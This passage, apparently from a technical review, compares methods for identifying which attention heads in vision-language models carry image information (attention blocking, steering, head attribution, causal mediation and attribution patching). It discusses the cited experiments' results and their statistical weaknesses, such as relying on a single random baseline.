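Before the intervention, the correct letter had a probability of 0.995 with the matching photograph and 0.217 with the other. In a repeat of the experiment, blocking one selection changed these values to 0.883 and 0.230. The net loss was therefore 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

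The table gives the net loss for all 12 selections in the main experiment. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer averaged between −0.004 and 0.002.

| Question used to find heads | Attention read from | Comic panels | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a position | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Gives a position | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Gives a position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
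| Describes an object | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Describes an object | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Describes an object | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Heads found with described objects and the question's tokens stand out, with a loss of about 0.12. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of these two selections with 250 random sets, and the selections' losses were 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random average. They compared each of the other ten selections with only 20 random sets, too few for any result to remain significant after correction for 12 tests.

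The 100 heads that attend most to the whole image had a net loss of −0.002, so total image attention did not identify heads that the model depends on. They shared 38 to 48 heads with each of the four selections from question tokens. Heads selected from the last token also attended strongly to the image, but blocking them had no effect. High attention to an image is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter unless researchers also choose a suitable position at which to measure it.

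The loss is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. The test with the mismatched photograph can't rule this out, because the model is already close to guessing with that photograph and its performance can't fall much further. So Kadir and Sonntag also blocked attention to the image in sets of heads chosen to be disruptive, including three complete layers and 400 random heads. None of these sets had a net loss above 0.025. In most of them, blocking attention to text instead lowered the probability of the correct answer on a text question by 0.23 to 0.78.

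Even so, a loss of 0.12 is modest for an intervention on 9% of the heads, since the model still gave the correct letter an average probability of 0.88. Other heads, or text positions that already contained image information, must have supplied most of the information it needed. The result isn't comparable with the explained-variance results, because reversing a head's whole output is a much stronger intervention than hiding the image from it.

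A harder task produced larger effects. Each picture contained four photographs in a grid, and Kadir and Sonntag blocked the selected heads from attending to either the photograph that showed the answer or another one. The difference in probability between the two interventions can't come from general damage, because both hide an area of the same size. Completely greying out the answer photograph gave a difference of 0.72, the highest possible. Hiding it from the two strongest selections of heads gave 0.38 and 0.33. Heads found from the answer's tokens now mattered too, with differences of 0.18 to 0.27, while those found from the last token stayed below 0.01.

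The pattern holds only partly in other models. For heads found with described objects and question tokens, the ImageNet loss was 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, both larger than for any of the 20 random sets. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, the loss was almost as large for heads found from the last token, at 0.024. On eight other benchmarks, last-token heads in Qwen3.5-9B were as necessary as the rest. Researchers therefore can't assume that the question's tokens are the right place to read attention in a new model.

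### How one random set can mislead

Some studies validate their selection by steering the chosen heads, forcing them to attend to a particular part of the image and checking whether the answer follows. *Gaze Heads* reports that answers followed the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. According to Kadir and Sonntag, its random baseline was a single set of 100 heads, and the baseline for visual retrieval heads, which were tested by masking, was a single set of 20.

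Kadir and Sonntag repeated the steering test with grids of four photographs, each showing one of the four possible answers. They steered the same heads once towards the correct photograph *c* and once towards a wrong one *d*:

$$\text{steering score} = P(c \mid \text{steer to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d)$$

The 12 selections scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Individual random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and no selection beat all of its random sets.

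The heads found with photographs, described objects and question tokens scored 0.148, and their 20 random sets averaged 0.147. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the selected heads and 12 did worse. A study with only one random set would probably have concluded that the selected heads steer better than chance, but it could easily have concluded the opposite.

Only testing more random sets can reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of heads. With 400 images, the score of one random set is quite precise, but a different set can have a completely different score. The number of sets needed depends on the test. In the blocking test, the scores of the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so even a few sets would have been enough to detect a loss of 0.12.

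The strength of the steering may explain some of the spread. The intervention adds a number β to the target's scores and subtracts it from those of the rest of the image before the attention weights are computed. With the usual value of 10,000, the target receives almost all of the head's attention and the text receives none, which rarely happens in normal operation. In a small trial with β = 3, two selections scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. Kadir and Sonntag treat this result as preliminary because they used only five random sets per selection.

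### Attending to an image and passing on its content

In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues compared where heads attend with what their attention vectors contain. They call heads that attend mostly to the right image "pointer heads" and heads whose attention vectors identify that image "writer heads".

To find pointer heads, the researchers gave four models prompts with five or six photographs between unrelated passages of text. The model had to choose which of four captions described, for example, the photograph with a zebra. All four captions mentioned a zebra, so the model had to find the right photograph first. At the last mention of "zebra", they recorded which photograph each head attended to most.

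The best pointer head chose the right photograph in 87% to 92% of prompts, compared with 18% by chance. The same head, number 10 in layer 21, ranked first in all four models. The two larger models share one language model and the two smaller ones share another, which makes this agreement less surprising. When the researchers used that head to search among ten images in a different benchmark, Visual Haystacks, it found the right one 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP and 75% for a specialised retrieval model.

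The models answered only 66% to 68% of the yes-or-no questions about those images correctly, which is worse than this head's attention might suggest. Guessing would give 50%. Finding the right image is a different task from judging what it contains, but these results show that strong attention to the right image doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

To find writer heads, Park, Yu and colleagues had each head's trained retriever pick the right photograph from 1,200. The best heads succeeded 47% to 60% of the time, and the median head 8% to 10%. Some good writers were not among the top hundred pointers. When the researchers removed the part of these heads' vectors that came from the right image's tokens, the success rate fell by roughly half. The heads did attend to the image, but not strongly enough to rank high on attention. Some of their remaining information may have come through text tokens.

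Zeroing heads in the top hundred of both rankings usually did the most damage. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, when the prompt contained five or more images, zeroing 25 or more heads that were only good pointers did at least as much damage as zeroing heads that ranked high on both.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. Park, Yu and colleagues used only three sets of random heads and drew them from the entire model, although the selected heads lie mostly in the middle layers. And the two rankings agree more at the top than further down, so heads in the top hundred of both probably include the strongest pointers. Removing these shared heads may do more damage because they attend more strongly to the right image, rather than because they also pass on its content. Comparing heads with equal attention scores but different writer scores would separate the two explanations.

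A prompt with only one image has no wrong image for a head to attend to. The closest equivalent for classification would be to rank heads by both attention to the object and class separability, then separately disable those that rank high on both, on only one, and on neither.

### Removing heads in random groups

Ranking heads by the effect of an intervention is more direct. Removing heads one at a time works poorly, though, because other heads can compensate. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. For 80% of images, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the correct answer's logit. There are also far too many combinations of heads to test every one.

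Their solution, head attribution, tests a random sample of combinations and estimates the contribution of each head from the results. They asked for the main object in a photograph, in a single word and without a list of classes. For each image, the method has five steps:

1. Choose 75% of the heads at random and cut them off from the image, by replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with averages from 100 other images.
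2. Record the logit of the correct answer, relative to the average logit of the vocabulary.
3. Repeat with new random choices until there are 10,000 results.
4. Rescale the logits so that 1 is the value with all heads intact and 0 is the value with all heads cut off.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the rescaled logit from the list of intact heads.

With $x_h = 1$ for an intact head and $x_h = 0$ for one that is cut off, the regression is

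$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the head's score, which estimates how much the logit rises, on average, when head *h* can use the image. The regression is regularised, meaning that large coefficients are penalised, which prevents it from fitting chance fluctuations with hundreds of small contributions.

Removing most of the heads reveals which ones back each other up. Suppose either of two heads can supply 0.4 of the rescaled logit, and having both adds nothing. Removing one from the intact model changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time gives both a score of zero. If 75% of heads are removed at random, the second head is absent about three times out of four. In those cases the first head makes a difference of 0.4, so its average effect is about 0.3.

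The reverse happens with heads that work only in combination. If two heads contribute 0.4 together and nothing separately, removing either from the intact model eliminates the full 0.4. In the random trials, each head's partner is present only a quarter of the time, so its average effect is about 0.1. Head attribution can therefore underrate such heads. The intervention limits this problem somewhat, because heads that are cut off from the image can still pass on information from text positions.

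The regression explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in held-out results in ten models, and 83% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. So the effects of heads are close to additive when most heads are cut off, though not in the intact model.

### How head attribution compares with other rankings

Kim and colleagues compared their ranking with three others: a random order, total attention to the image, and the effect of removing each head alone. They considered a ranking better if it needed fewer heads in each of two tests. In the first, they started with every head cut off from the image and restored heads in order of rank until the logit exceeded 0.8. In the second, they started with the intact model and cut off the highest-ranked heads until the logit fell below 0.2.

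Head attribution needed the fewest heads in both tests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this held for every threshold tried, and for sketches and clip art. But the tests favour head attribution because they use the same images, intervention and logit as the regression, whereas the attention ranking uses none of the measured logits. A fairer test would rank the heads on one set of images, then disable them in a different way and measure accuracy on another set. The comparison also leaves out explained variance, the logit lens and class separability.

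Reducing the logit to 0.2 required many more heads than restoring it to 0.8, and the difference grew with model size. A small group of heads can therefore be sufficient for the answer without all of them being necessary, because other groups may also be sufficient.

The coefficients had no significant correlation with the heads' total attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. This fits the finding that the most image-focused heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were unnecessary. Kim and colleagues measured attention to the whole image, averaged over all text tokens, so their result doesn't count against scores based on attention to a target region.

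They also applied the logit lens to the highest-ranked heads. For a picture of a dog, the top head's output decoded to words such as "dog" and "fetch", but the second head's output decoded mostly to fragments such as "oga" and "heits". Rankings based on class words would probably miss the second head. The outputs of other important heads decoded to broader words, such as "animal" and "camera".

Similar heads tended to matter for different images of the same object, even when its size and position varied. Some heads mattered for nearly every image, while others mattered only for certain objects. The heads' scores also changed little when the prompt was reworded. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores from nine other ways of asking for the main object had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 with the original scores.

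Head attribution and the blocking experiments give different results about where image information enters the text. Kim and colleagues let the most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B use the image only at the final token and parts of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn. The model kept 98% of the logit that these heads supplied. The words of the question received little image information, and blocking the final token had the largest effect.

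Kadir and Sonntag found that hiding the image from their selected heads at the final token alone had no effect. Hiding it at all the text positions between the image and the final token lowered the probability by 0.140. Those positions include the markers of the model's turn as well as the question, so the findings partly agree. The remaining difference may come from the models or from the task, because a multiple-choice question requires the model to compare the image with the listed options. Either way, a ranking that uses only the last token may miss heads that matter at earlier positions in the prompt.

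### Replacing outputs with those from another image

Causal mediation analysis reverses the usual procedure by starting with an input that the model can't answer correctly and adding the output of one head from a run in which it answered correctly. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) applied this to LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They tested the models on saying whether an object is present, which they call classification, and on giving the coordinates of a box around it.

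For each head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a photograph in which the model recognises an object. This is the source image.
2. Remove the object with an image-editing model that fills in the background, and check that the model no longer detects it. This is the base image.
3. Run the model on the source image and save the head's output at the positions of the prompt.
4. Run it on the base image, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
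5. Measure how far the correct answer for the source image recovers.

They measure recovery by perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If the answer is a single token with probability *p*, its perplexity is 1/*p*. The head's score is the mediation fraction:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

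Here *P* stands for perplexity, not probability. A score of 1 means this head alone restores the answer completely, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative score means its output makes the correct answer less likely.

Using perplexity can make a head look more powerful than it is. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the source image and 0.1 for the base image, and one head raises the base image's probability to 0.2. The perplexity is 1.1 for the source image, and the head lowers it from 10 to 5 for the base image, so the mediation fraction is about 0.56. But the head closed only an eighth of the gap in probability, and the model would still answer "no". For a single image, both scales rank the heads in the same order, but averaging over images can change the ranking.

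Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 image pairs. Nearly all heads scored close to zero, and the exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Classification involved more heads, spread over more layers, than localisation did. The two tasks shared two of their ten highest-ranked heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. They shared 15 to 20 of their top 50, compared with two or three for unrelated rankings.

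A high mediation fraction shows that a head's output can help restore the answer, but not that the model needs it. If either of two heads is enough, patching either one restores the answer, but removing only one does no harm. The researchers therefore also zeroed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest mediation fraction, and plotted accuracy against the share of heads removed.

Removing the heads critical for localisation lowered localisation accuracy much more than removing heads with scores near zero. Removing the heads critical for classification also lowered localisation accuracy strongly, although the two groups share few heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model identifies an object first and then works out where it is. Their plots don't include classification accuracy, so they don't show how much classification depends on the heads with the highest classification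 scores.

The control group also makes the contrast look larger. Most heads with scores near zero lie outside the critical layers, so the curves compare different layers as well as different heads. Localisation depends on many processing steps, so a drop after removing classification heads doesn't prove that recognition was the step that failed.

For image classification, the choice of base image determines what the ranking measures. If the base image lacks the object, a head can score highly by indicating that an object is present, without distinguishing a beagle from a dachshund. If the base image shows another class, the head has to supply information that separates the two classes.

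NOTICE, a method that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based on image pairs of this kind. It replaces an image with one that has a different meaning, instead of corrupting it with random noise. Noise produces inputs unlike any real photograph, so a head's response to it may be weak evidence about recognition. Kadir and Sonntag similarly paired each question with a photograph of the wrong class. The images in a pair should differ in little besides the class, since a change of background or lighting can also change the outputs of many heads.

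### Cost, labels and assumptions

The table compares the scores for a model of about a thousand heads. A run is one pass of an input through the model.

| Score | Runs | Labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to a target | 1 per question | Location of the target | Heads that attend to the target pass on something useful |
| Writer score | 1 per prompt, plus training for every head | The right image in each prompt | The model can use what a trained retriever finds |
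| Head attribution | 10,000 per image | Correct answer | Effects measured with most heads cut off apply to the intact model |
| Causal mediation | About 1,000 per image pair | Correct answer and a paired image | One head's output still makes sense in a run on another image |

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. To calculate attention scores, Kadir and Sonntag needed 400 six-panel picture strips per dataset, with one question per strip or one per panel. Causal mediation with 50 image pairs takes about 51,000 runs in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Head attribution takes two million runs for 200 images, which Kim and colleagues estimate at about 0.81 GPU-hours per image, or 160 GPU-hours in total.

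Gradients can reduce the cost of patching. In attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, researchers estimate the effect of replacing a head's output instead of measuring it:

$$\Delta z \approx \left( o_h^{\text{source}} - o_h^{\text{base}} \right) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_h}$$

The gradient measures how the answer's logit *z* responds to a small change in the head's output. One run on each image and one backward pass give estimates for every head. The estimate can be wrong when the head's two outputs differ greatly, because the logit may not keep changing at the same rate.

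Researchers can also use a quick-to-compute score to narrow the search before they measure effects, for example by limiting head attribution to 200 heads with high attention scores. The regression would then have 200 coefficients to estimate instead of 1,024, so it could use fewer runs. But the final ranking would leave out any head that the attention score missed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ranking heads by attention from the wrong token selected 100 heads that the model did not need.
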